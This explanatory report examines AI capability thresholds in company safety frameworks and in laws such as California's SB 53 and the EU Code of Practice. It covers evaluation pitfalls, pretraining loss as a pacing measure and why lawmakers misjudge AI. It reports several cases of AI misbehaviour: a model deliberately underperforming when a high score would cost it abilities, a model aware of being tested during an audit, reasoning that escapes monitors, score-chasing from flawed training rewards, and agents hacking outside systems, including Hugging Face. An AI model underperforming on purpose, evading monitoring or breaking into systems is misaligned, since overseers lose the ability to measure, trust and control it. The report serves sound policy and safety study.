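The other two companies follow the same steps with different wording. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, "High" and "Critical". One way a model can reach Critical in cybersecurity is by being able to develop, without human help, working zero-day exploits of every severity against many well-defended critical systems. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, has a threshold for models that could "systematically and substantially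 change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts" and so cause severe harm.

Testers can get fairly close to checking OpenAI's threshold directly by giving a model well-defended software and seeing what it breaks. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on what counts as "substantially", and it would be hard to justify an experiment that really changed people's beliefs in a high-stakes situation.

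### What the companies added and dropped

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, treated a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help as a main warning sign. A year later Anthropic replaced it with the ability to automate AI research, which it considered a more direct route to danger. The 2023 policy also committed the company not to train more capable models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace of AI development.

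Anthropic now publishes safety plans and regular risk reports instead. The blogger Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August 2026 report covered events only up to July 15, which he thought was a long delay given how fast models were changing.

OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. In April 2025 the company dropped persuasion, saying it would address this through its rules for how models behave and how customers use them. It also replaced autonomy with self-improvement and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research. Five months later Google DeepMind added manipulation, much the same ability as persuasion, to its own framework. The companies disagreed about whether a threshold was the right way to handle it, and no discovery made in between explains the difference.

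### What lawmakers borrowed

California's SB 53 lets large frontier developers set their own capability thresholds. Each developer must publish how it defines and assesses thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident). It also chooses the tests and safeguards. The state can seek a penalty if a developer doesn't follow its published framework, but the Act contains no standard for deciding that a threshold is too high.

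An incident counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft "with no meaningful human oversight".

An earlier draft of the bill was broader on cyberattacks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis, *SB 53*, lists the draft's "dangerous capabilities", including the capacity to "Conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The enacted definition leaves out assistance. A month before Governor Newsom signed the bill, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Because a person directed that campaign, a similar attack would probably fall outside the Act's definition of catastrophic risk even if it did several billion dollars of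 damage. Models could already assist in such attacks when the Legislature voted, and the Legislature had seen a draft that would have covered that ability.

The committee also proposed duties to publish capability thresholds and to disclose when a model exceeded one. The final Act kept the first duty but replaced the second with the summary of risk assessments that accompanies each new frontier model.

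The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific. Signing is voluntary, but a company can follow the code to show compliance with the AI Act. Companies that sign the safety chapter must assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. For each of the four, they define risk tiers by what a model can do and decide in advance which tiers are acceptable.

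### Which abilities are on the lists

| Ability | Anthropic, February 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping to make biological or chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No formal threshold | Yes | Yes | Only without meaningful human oversight | Yes |
| Speeding up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | As a source of other risks |
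| Manipulating people | No | Dropped | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sabotage, or escaping control | Yes | For research only | Exploratory | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI gives the clearest criteria for excluding a risk. It tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or impossible to undo. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is far above California's thresholds.

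These criteria keep the list short enough to test, but they exclude harm that builds up slowly or affects people one at a time. None of the frameworks has a threshold for a chatbot's ability to become a lonely teenager's closest confidant, which was already the subject of lawsuits when OpenAI revised its list. The EU's manipulation category comes closest, but it covers attempts to target large populations or important decision-makers. A company following the Code could still include emotional dependence among the other risks it must look for.

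Leaving an ability out because companies can't measure it is more questionable. If they set thresholds only for what they can measure, they may keep missing an ability because nobody has built a test for it.

### How tests get the answer wrong

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, has warned that capability evaluations are "not on track for the role they are expected to play". Some evaluations overstate ability, since a model can answer textbook questions correctly and still be little help to a novice in a laboratory. But most of the known problems make a model look weaker than it is, which is the more dangerous error when a low score means that no safeguards apply.

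*Elicitation* is testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do. They can give it better instructions and tools, allow several attempts, or train it further on similar tasks. Poor elicitation can hide most of an ability. GPT-4 Turbo fixed almost ten times as many software bugs once Princeton researchers gave it a suitable interface. Refusals can also hide an ability. A model that refuses to discuss viruses will fail a virology test even if it could answer every question correctly, and a determined user may later find a way around the refusal.

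Testers can avoid that problem if the developer gives them a version that doesn't refuse. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 forum post about that model's release, Anthropic seemed to have given British government testers only shallow access, whereas Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off.

Testers may also stop a model too early. AI agents write tokens as they plan, try things and check results, and most tests cap how many they can write. In 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined how much this cap matters, using 211 software tasks from the evaluation group METR and 78 hacking puzzles of its own. For each task, it found the fewest tokens any tested model had used to succeed, and compared that number with how long the task takes a skilled person.

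Tokens rose with human time, roughly as

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^a, with a between 0.7 and 1.0

so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens. A one-minute task takes thousands, an hour's work takes millions, and a week's work runs into billions. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones a safety threshold is about. AISI has a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model it tested could complete the attack with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

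The token budget can greatly change a headline result. AISI estimated the length of hacking task that the best recent models complete 80 percent of the time. It was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the larger budget also made the past year's progress look about 60 percent faster. A developer that set its threshold at an eight-hour task could report the same model as well below or well above it, depending on the budget.

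More tokens do not always help. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget, probably because it had no way to check its answers. AISI's evidence about human time comes only from software and hacking, so it may not apply to biology.

Some tests become too easy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark on reproducing research results where models' scores rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what its tasks could measure. The title of a later METR report describes abilities relevant to AI research as "harder to measure". Developers usually want to show that a model is below a threshold, and a test on which every model gets top marks can't establish that.

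Developers then turn to evidence that outsiders cannot see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, notes that the company's case relied substantially on non-public material, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. METR got answers to more than two dozen questions, but the public has to trust both organisations.

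A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. In 2024, Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet arithmetic problems, along with documents indicating that its developer would remove some of its abilities if it scored well. Its accuracy fell from 99 percent to 34 percent. The experiment used harmless arithmetic and planted documents, so it shows only that a model can underperform when it has a reason to. But a capability threshold creates such a reason, because a high score brings restrictions. Companies are expected to guard against this under the EU's Code, but the Code cannot give them a reliable method.

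### When a developer cannot rule an ability out

Companies have mostly responded to inconclusive tests by applying safeguards early. Anthropic did so with Opus 4, without concluding that the model had crossed the company's threshold. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could use a computer, as High in biology, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. It did the same for cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Google DeepMind uses a lower "alert threshold" as an early warning, and reported in August 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached it for weapons of mass destruction.

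This reverses the burden of proof, since the developer must apply the safeguards unless it can show that the model lacks the ability. That seems the right response to tests that mainly underestimate what models can do, but the filters also block harmless questions from people such as biology students. An announcement that a model has crossed a threshold is also weak evidence that it has the feared ability, since it shows only that the developer could not rule the ability out.

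OpenAI's 2026 "Critical" cybersecurity rating for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra has firmer support. The AI Security Institute reported in December that its own test results, including break-ins to its hardest simulated company network, were consistent with the rating. Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI was to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Both models are nonetheless in public use, with safeguards that were switched off for the institute's tests. Preventing misuse therefore depends heavily on whether those safeguards work, and OpenAI itself judges whether they do.

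### A limit on how well a model predicts text

By the autumn of 2026, some people inside the companies wanted a more forceful trigger. In a September essay, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for voluntary commitments to become mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies, according to Mink's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*. Supporters speak of "pacing the frontier", which AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines as moderating when developers build AI above a specified level of capability. Pacing requires a measure of capability that competitors can share.

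Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. To find its loss, testers take text the model has not seen, record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the logarithms:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log(probability given to the correct next token)

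where N is the number of tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a 50 percent chance would have a loss of 0.69, using natural logarithms. At 60 percent the loss would be 0.51, so lower is better. *Perplexity* is the same quantity in another form.

Pachocki also published the losses of OpenAI's own models. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. Under his proposal, developers would agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

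Loss has some advantages as a trigger. A developer can measure it before reinforcement learning, a stage that may bring out dangerous behaviour. Better algorithms also lower the loss, so a loss limit would catch a model that reached the frontier with little compute. For that reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called loss "directionally much better than just compute".

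But nobody knows in advance what a model with a given loss will be able to do, so a limit of 0.70 is a guess about danger, much as 10^26 was. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that Pachocki acknowledged that loss is remote from practical safety tests, hard to compare between companies, and insensitive to progress outside pretraining. They think a limit on loss would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down.

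Anthropic replied on December 4, in the same article by Jared Kaplan that disclosed how little compute most Claude models had used. Kaplan praised the publication of the figures and released Anthropic's own, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes them in detail.

Loss misses whatever reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan compared OpenAI's figures with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of finished models into one score:

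| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also had the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. In early 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that AI laws assumed progress would come from larger pretraining runs just as companies were turning to other methods. The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which supports the warning for that period. But it fell steeply in 2026, so a rule that ignored pretraining would also have become outdated.

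Kaplan's second objection was that developers could easily make the loss look worse without weakening the finished product, by changing how training winds down or giving the model a slightly different objective. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which could be extremely capable and presumably still predict ordinary text badly. Customers pay for ability, not low pretraining loss, so a company that made its model score badly on a broad capability index would have to sell a worse model or lie about the results.

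The third objection is that companies under such a limit might take a smaller pretrained model and apply much heavier reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of training tasks at that stage, and a mistake in how one awards points can teach a model to chase scores. Kaplan released misalignment scores from an automated audit of four recent models, where lower is better. They fell steadily from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan called this preliminary, and the evidence is thin because the models all come from one company. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because of the audit.

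OpenAI has the opposite worry, that stronger pretraining lets a model do more reasoning without writing it down, so nobody can monitor it. Kaplan conceded that OpenAI had found evidence of this, but argued that the models used as monitors would improve too. Neither company has data that settle which risk is greater.

The two companies' losses are also hard to compare. Anthropic's best released model has a loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's has 0.761, but outsiders can infer almost nothing from this about which is better, because companies use different test texts and divide text into tokens differently. A shared limit would need a common test text that no developer had trained on.

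Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measurements: a capability index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how much people remain involved in that research. Outside evaluators with employee-like access would test models before release, which both companies have promised to allow. Testing before release matters because Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's index, while the best model it had released scored 179.4. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had included such evaluators among several principles for legislation.

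Kaplan also supported Amodei's idea of a cooling-off period. After training a new frontier model, a company would wait some days before using it for AI research, so that evaluators could examine it. The wait would begin when training ended, before anyone knew what the model could do. Somebody would still have to define a frontier model, but an error in a capability test would not prevent the wait, and evaluators would have time to find the error.

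## Why do lawmakers misjudge what AI can do?

Drafters have imagined weapons that understand their commanders and a digital tape deck in every home, but overlooked general-purpose models and chatbots that lonely people confide in. Scholars and campaigners have offered at least six explanations for such errors. Several can be true at once, but each predicts a different pattern of errors, so the cases can provide evidence for or against it.

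### Too early to know, too late to change

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government can easily change its course but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built businesses and habits around the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. His example was the car. In the 1900s a British royal commission thought the car's worst problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads, a real nuisance that the government knew how to deal with.

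If timing is the main cause of error, we would expect early rules to regulate many imagined capabilities, and late rules to describe the technology accurately but have little power to change it.

The first prediction holds fairly well. The European Commission designed its 2021 proposal for AI systems that each did one task, just as models that could do many were arriving. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, expect lawmakers to keep struggling with AI's effect on jobs because its abilities have grown quickly and unevenly. They cite OpenAI's o1, which was suddenly good at mathematics, where earlier models had been notoriously weak. Legislatures are also slow. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, found federal AI measures that took more than a year to pass, including one that took 664 days. By comparison,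 OpenAI released GPT-5.1 less than 100 days after GPT-5.

Collingridge's dilemma explains missed capabilities less well than imagined ones. Weapons had been choosing their own targets for decades when the British Ministry of Defence adopted a definition of autonomy that excluded them. Employers were already using software to rank applicants when New York City passed its hiring law in 2021. Companion apps were well established when New York and California regulated them, but a company can add a procedure for suicidal users without rebuilding its product. These lawmakers had the knowledge they needed to regulate the technology, and probably still had the power to change it.

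### What developers know first

Developers can test a model months before anyone outside the company has heard of it. If lawmakers misjudge AI because they lack this early access, they would be wrong mostly about unreleased models and make few mistakes about products that anyone can try.

In September 2026, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). California's Legislature had already tried to address this problem with SB 53, which requires summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of their models. But the law exempts these summaries from the state's public-records law and limits access to officials with a specific need to know, according to its text in AGORA, a public archive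 of AI laws and policies. The people drafting the next bill may therefore never see them.

Members of Congress have proposed that the government do its own testing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models.

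Secrecy explains lawmakers' errors about the newest models better than it explains the years in which nobody regulated AI companions. Much of what lawmakers missed was public, including GPT-3 and Replika. Developers are also not always the first to learn of a harm. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. Internal monitoring had detected 24 of them, or 5 percent. The other 456 came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits. The true share detected internally is probably higher, because the database is likely to miss failures that companies found and fixed quietly.

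### What drafters can count

Officials who must apply a rule to thousands of products prefer a trigger they can check. That preference would explain the 40-bit key limit, the MTOPS limit and the threshold of 10^26 operations. All three were easy to state but became worse measures of the danger over time.

Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to update the Act's definitions. It has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria are sensible, but all three favour a number over a judgment about what a model can do.

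New York City's bias audit shows the same preference for what can be counted, even though fairness is hard to quantify. Curl and Rozenshtein cite at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which cannot be satisfied together. The city chose the impact ratio, which an auditor can calculate in an afternoon.

Lawmakers often regulate abilities they can't measure, which the explanation also predicts they would avoid. California's companion chatbot law applies to chatbots capable of meeting someone's "social needs", which nobody can measure. The EU bans manipulative techniques without a scale for manipulation. So the wish to measure things seems to influence how drafters define when a law applies more than which dangers they choose to address.

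### The first comparison

Lawyers faced with a new technology usually ask what it resembles, as the House committee did in 1986 when it likened old email to business records. Crootof and Ard argue that such a comparison draws attention to some features and away from others, which favours one legal response. Once a court or legislature relies on the comparison, later courts tend to follow, and companies arrange their business around the result. Crootof and Ard call this danger "inappropriate entrenchment", and want lawmakers and judges to explain openly why they chose an analogy and to re-examine it regularly.

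If this account is right, rules should fail where the new thing differs from the old one. The EU's AI Act fits that prediction closely. The Commission treated AI like lifts and toys, which have an intended purpose and a date of sale. The Act has had the most trouble with models that have no particular purpose and with tests that happen before any sale.

Harms that resemble something already regulated should also get fuller rules, and there is evidence that they do. Curl and Rozenshtein think privacy may be easier to regulate than other AI risks because states can adapt their existing data-protection laws. California, for example, amended its privacy law to cover personal information in the output of AI systems. Hung and colleagues found that federal documents refer more widely to privacy and computer security than to risks without an established legal category, such as those from interactions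 between AI agents.

But the EU added duties for general-purpose models about three years after the proposal, so a poor comparison need not last. Crootof and Ard note that whether early mistakes get corrected depends partly on the size, concentration and political power of the groups they affect. Nevada soon replaced a definition that threatened carmakers, but the 180-day rule for email, which affected millions of people with little reason to organise, is still in the statute.

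### Shared pictures of the future

In 2009 the science-policy scholars Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term *sociotechnical imaginary* for a picture of the future that a society shares and builds its technology policy around. They compared the United States and South Korea, whose nuclear power policies differed even though the physics was the same. American officials saw themselves as containing a dangerous technology, while South Korean officials saw it as a means of national development.

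If lawmakers rely on such pictures, they will regulate the ability that everyone is talking about, whether or not it exists. In a 2021 essay, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel made a related point about some criticism of technology, which he called "criti-hype". A company claims that its software can steer people's behaviour, and a critic repeats the claim as a warning instead of checking it, which gives the company free advertising. Criti-hype resembles the "functionality assumption" that Raji and colleagues found in AI policy.

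The EU's ban on emotion recognition is a partial counterexample. Its drafters did not simply believe the sellers, since the official reasons for the ban include evidence that the software works badly. A vivid image can also draw lawmakers' attention to something AI can actually do. American states passed laws on deepfakes after fake images had gone viral. According to Curl and Rozenshtein, more than half of states now restrict deceptive AI-generated campaign material or require labels on it, and nearly all prohibit sexual deepfakes made without consent. Lawmakers have passed much less legislation on other kinds of AI misinformation.

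The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a stronger version of the charge, that distant fears draw attention away from present harms. In experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025, reading headlines about AI destroying humanity made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about readers, but legislatures may behave differently because their time in session is limited.

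What lawmakers foresee also depends on who they are. By early 2022, more than half the cases in the AI Incident Database involved harm to psychology, civil liberties, or social and political systems. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* attributes these cases to failures of imagination or representation, and suggests that more varied engineering teams could have avoided many of them. The same argument applies just as well to legislators.

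### A new name with the old definition

The White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which President Trump signed on September 29, is the clearest recent case of a government adopting a picture of the future. It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), Trump had proposed the name at the United Nations a week earlier and then held an online poll, in which it beat "superior intelligence" with 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes.

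Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order uses the term for whatever federal law already defines as AI. That definition covers a machine-based system that can, for human-defined objectives, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments", so it includes an ordinary spam filter. It also keeps the reference to human-defined objectives that the EU removed from its AI Act.

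The order therefore changes no legal definitions or duties. Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that existing regulations and contracts can also stay as they are. But the president's science adviser had 60 days, until about November 28, to propose to Congress a definition of SI and possible changes to the statutes that now refer to AI. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), expects agencies to start using the term in guidance and procurement documents, and warns that federal language may diverge from state laws and industry standards. Governor Newsom has ordered California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicts that Congress will not adopt the new name either, except for models at or near the level the term normally describes.

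Six days before the order, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that other politicians had proposed banning superintelligence. A ban that used the order's definition of that word would outlaw spam filters, while one that used the researchers' meaning would need a test for a system better than people at almost everything. That capability is imagined unless somebody has built such a system.

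### Lobbying over scope

Companies have an interest in what a rule covers, and their lobbying in Europe is well documented. In September 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a paper arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it for high-risk purposes. Time magazine published the paper in June 2023, a month after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for a licensing system. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group in Brussels, reported that Google and Microsoft had also lobbied against duties on general-purpose systems. Mistral, a French start-up with a former digital minister among its advisers, argued that the EU's AI Act should regulate applications instead of models. France took a similar position in the final negotiations.

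In California, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A year later, it endorsed SB 53. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with state rules if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final Act has a narrower provision that lets a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by following a state-approved federal standard.

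Critics draw opposite conclusions from this record. Some say firms promote distant risks to avoid present rules. After the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement in May 2023 about the risk of extinction from AI, critics including Timnit Gebru and Meredith Whittaker, both formerly of Google, argued that such warnings distract from the harm companies are already doing. Others say firms dismiss real dangers as distant when a law would make them act. In August 2024 two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, observed that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once a bill existed. Opponents of SB 1047 did use that kind of argument. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from San Jose, complained that the bill focused on hypothetical existential risks and neglected demonstrated ones such as discrimination and deepfakes.

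Both charges can be partly right, because a company may stress whichever risk leads to the lighter duty in a given debate. The documents show more firmly that model developers often wanted duties to fall on the businesses using their models. Their motives are harder to establish. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while describing a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. That could be criti-hype from the seller, but companies also list dangers in a prospectus because investors can sue over concealed risks.

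Lobbying did not always work. The EU kept its duties for general-purpose models, and California's Legislature passed SB 1047 before Newsom vetoed it. Lobbying helps explain why a gap in the rules remains after people notice it, but not why lawmakers imagine abilities in the first place. The Commission did not need a company to ask for a ban on subliminal techniques.

### Laws compared with recorded incidents

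Individual cases can support almost any of these explanations, so it would help to systematically compare the harms that AI laws name with counts of the harms that have occurred. No published study appears to do this directly. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matches 1,901 incidents with company filings. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compares incidents with federal court opinions and finds that discrimination and unequal performance made up 14.9 percent of incidents, while the corresponding category made up 4.7 percent of opinions.

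The closest work on laws is by Hung and colleagues. They took 684 federal documents from AGORA, dated between January 2020 and January 20, 2026, and used a list of 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored how fully each document covered each risk. For comparison they used the judgments of 272 experts on how vulnerable each part of the economy is, on a scale from 1 to 5. For each risk and sector they calculated

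attention gap = (expert rating − 1) / 4 − share of the documents on that risk that mention the sector

Experts gave finance a rating of 5, or extremely vulnerable, for fraud and manipulation, but only 20 percent of the documents on that risk mention finance. With the rating scaled to 1, the gap is about 1 − 0.2, or 0.8. Finance had the largest overall gap of any sector. Hung and colleagues caution that nearly all the gaps are positive because of how they are calculated, since few documents discuss every sector, so the scores can only be used to rank sectors. AGORA also leaves out most general laws, and many general laws apply to banks.

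Expert opinion is not a record of harm, and experts may share lawmakers' expectations about the future. *Visible to the Court* sorts about 990 cases from the AI Incident Database using the same MIT list, so a rough comparison with incidents is possible.

| Risk | Share of incidents | Federal documents mentioning it | Of those, documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 19.5% | 160 (23%) | 62 |
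| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 11.6% | 87 (13%) | 37 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 8.5% | 130 (19%) | 50 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 3.2% | 84 (12%) | 32 |

The percentages in the two columns are not directly comparable, since one document can mention many risks. But the table gives little sign that federal lawmakers ignored recorded harms. Fraud, the most common of the four, also got the most attention. Only 38 documents mentioned AI pursuing goals in conflict with human ones, fewer than half as many as mentioned discrimination, so fear of rogue AI had not kept federal lawmakers from paying attention to present harms.

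This evidence is thin, and the counts on both sides are unreliable. The documents include bills that never passed, and mentioning a risk is much weaker than imposing a duty. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which ran the classification, found that language models tend to label documents as covering risks that the documents do not really cover. Its *AI Governance Map* warns against relying on the apparently high coverage of "governance failure", one of the most frequently mentioned risks in the study by Hung and colleagues. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that the OECD's incident monitor can count one event twice if news articles about it appear more than four days apart, and that many harms never reach any database.

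Mumtaz and colleagues come closer to testing legal duties, but their headline figure is misleading. In 77.1 percent of their 480 incidents, they found no evidence of the monitoring that the EU's AI Act requires. The incidents date from 2020 to 2026, however, and the duty to monitor high-risk systems does not apply until December 2027. The researchers also relied on keywords in incident reports and excluded scams and other deliberate misuse from the sample.

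Only nine of the 684 documents in the federal data mentioned risks from interactions among AI agents, and one of those described detailed measures. Six months after the last document in the study, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

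## How often did the abilities that lawmakers anticipated turn out to be real?

The break-in at Hugging Face was the kind of danger that many people had dismissed as speculative two years earlier. In June 2023 *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In September 2024, while SB 1047 awaited his signature, Governor Newsom asked a conference audience, "What are the demonstrable risks in AI and what are the hypothetical risks?" Such complaints continued after the bill failed. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, wrote after the break-in that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" the public conversation about AI, as they seem to do about once a year.

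The bill's supporters never denied that it was meant for future models. *SB 1047* (2024), a June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes them as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The committee thought it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause one of the bill's critical harms. It also conceded that models with ten times as much training compute "may end up being completely harmless".

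The committee backed the bill anyway. It relied on an argument from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that legislatures move more slowly than AI, that nobody can reliably predict which tasks a new model will handle, and that models spread quickly once they exist. On this argument, waiting for concrete harms would "almost certainly result in regulation being too late".

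An early draft excused a developer from most duties if it could vouch, before training a model, that the model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "perpetual catch-22", because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist. The committee removed the exemption, so every developer above the threshold would have had to assess its model after training.

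When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he agreed with its supporters that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he asked for rules informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". That analysis is easier now. President Biden's October 2023 order had listed three abilities: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. SB 1047 listed similar dangers, and in other rules lawmakers anticipated automated AI research, election deepfakes and subliminal manipulation.

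### Cyberattack

Legislators had some evidence that AI could hack when they debated SB 1047. In April 2024, researchers at the University of Illinois tested an agent built on GPT-4 against 15 known software flaws. It exploited 87 percent of them when given their published descriptions and 7 percent without them. A month later, Britain's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) reported that leading models could solve hacking exercises for secondary-school pupils but struggled with university-level ones. These results fell far short of the harm described in the bill, which was mass casualties or $500 million of damage from attacks on critical infrastructure.

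In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. On December 1 the institute published results from a much harder test, Zero Energy. Its network has stronger security controls and lacks the deliberately planted way in that the earlier one had, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

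| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his staff had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

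The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public would not get the same help. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) concludes that the result does not show that anyone could have the public version break into a real company's network. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that such tests should include active defenders.

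GPT-6 Astra broke into Zero Energy in every completed run, but it failed most of another set of challenges, which use real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of the 226, or 38 percent, compared with 34, or 15 percent, for GPT-5.6 Sol.

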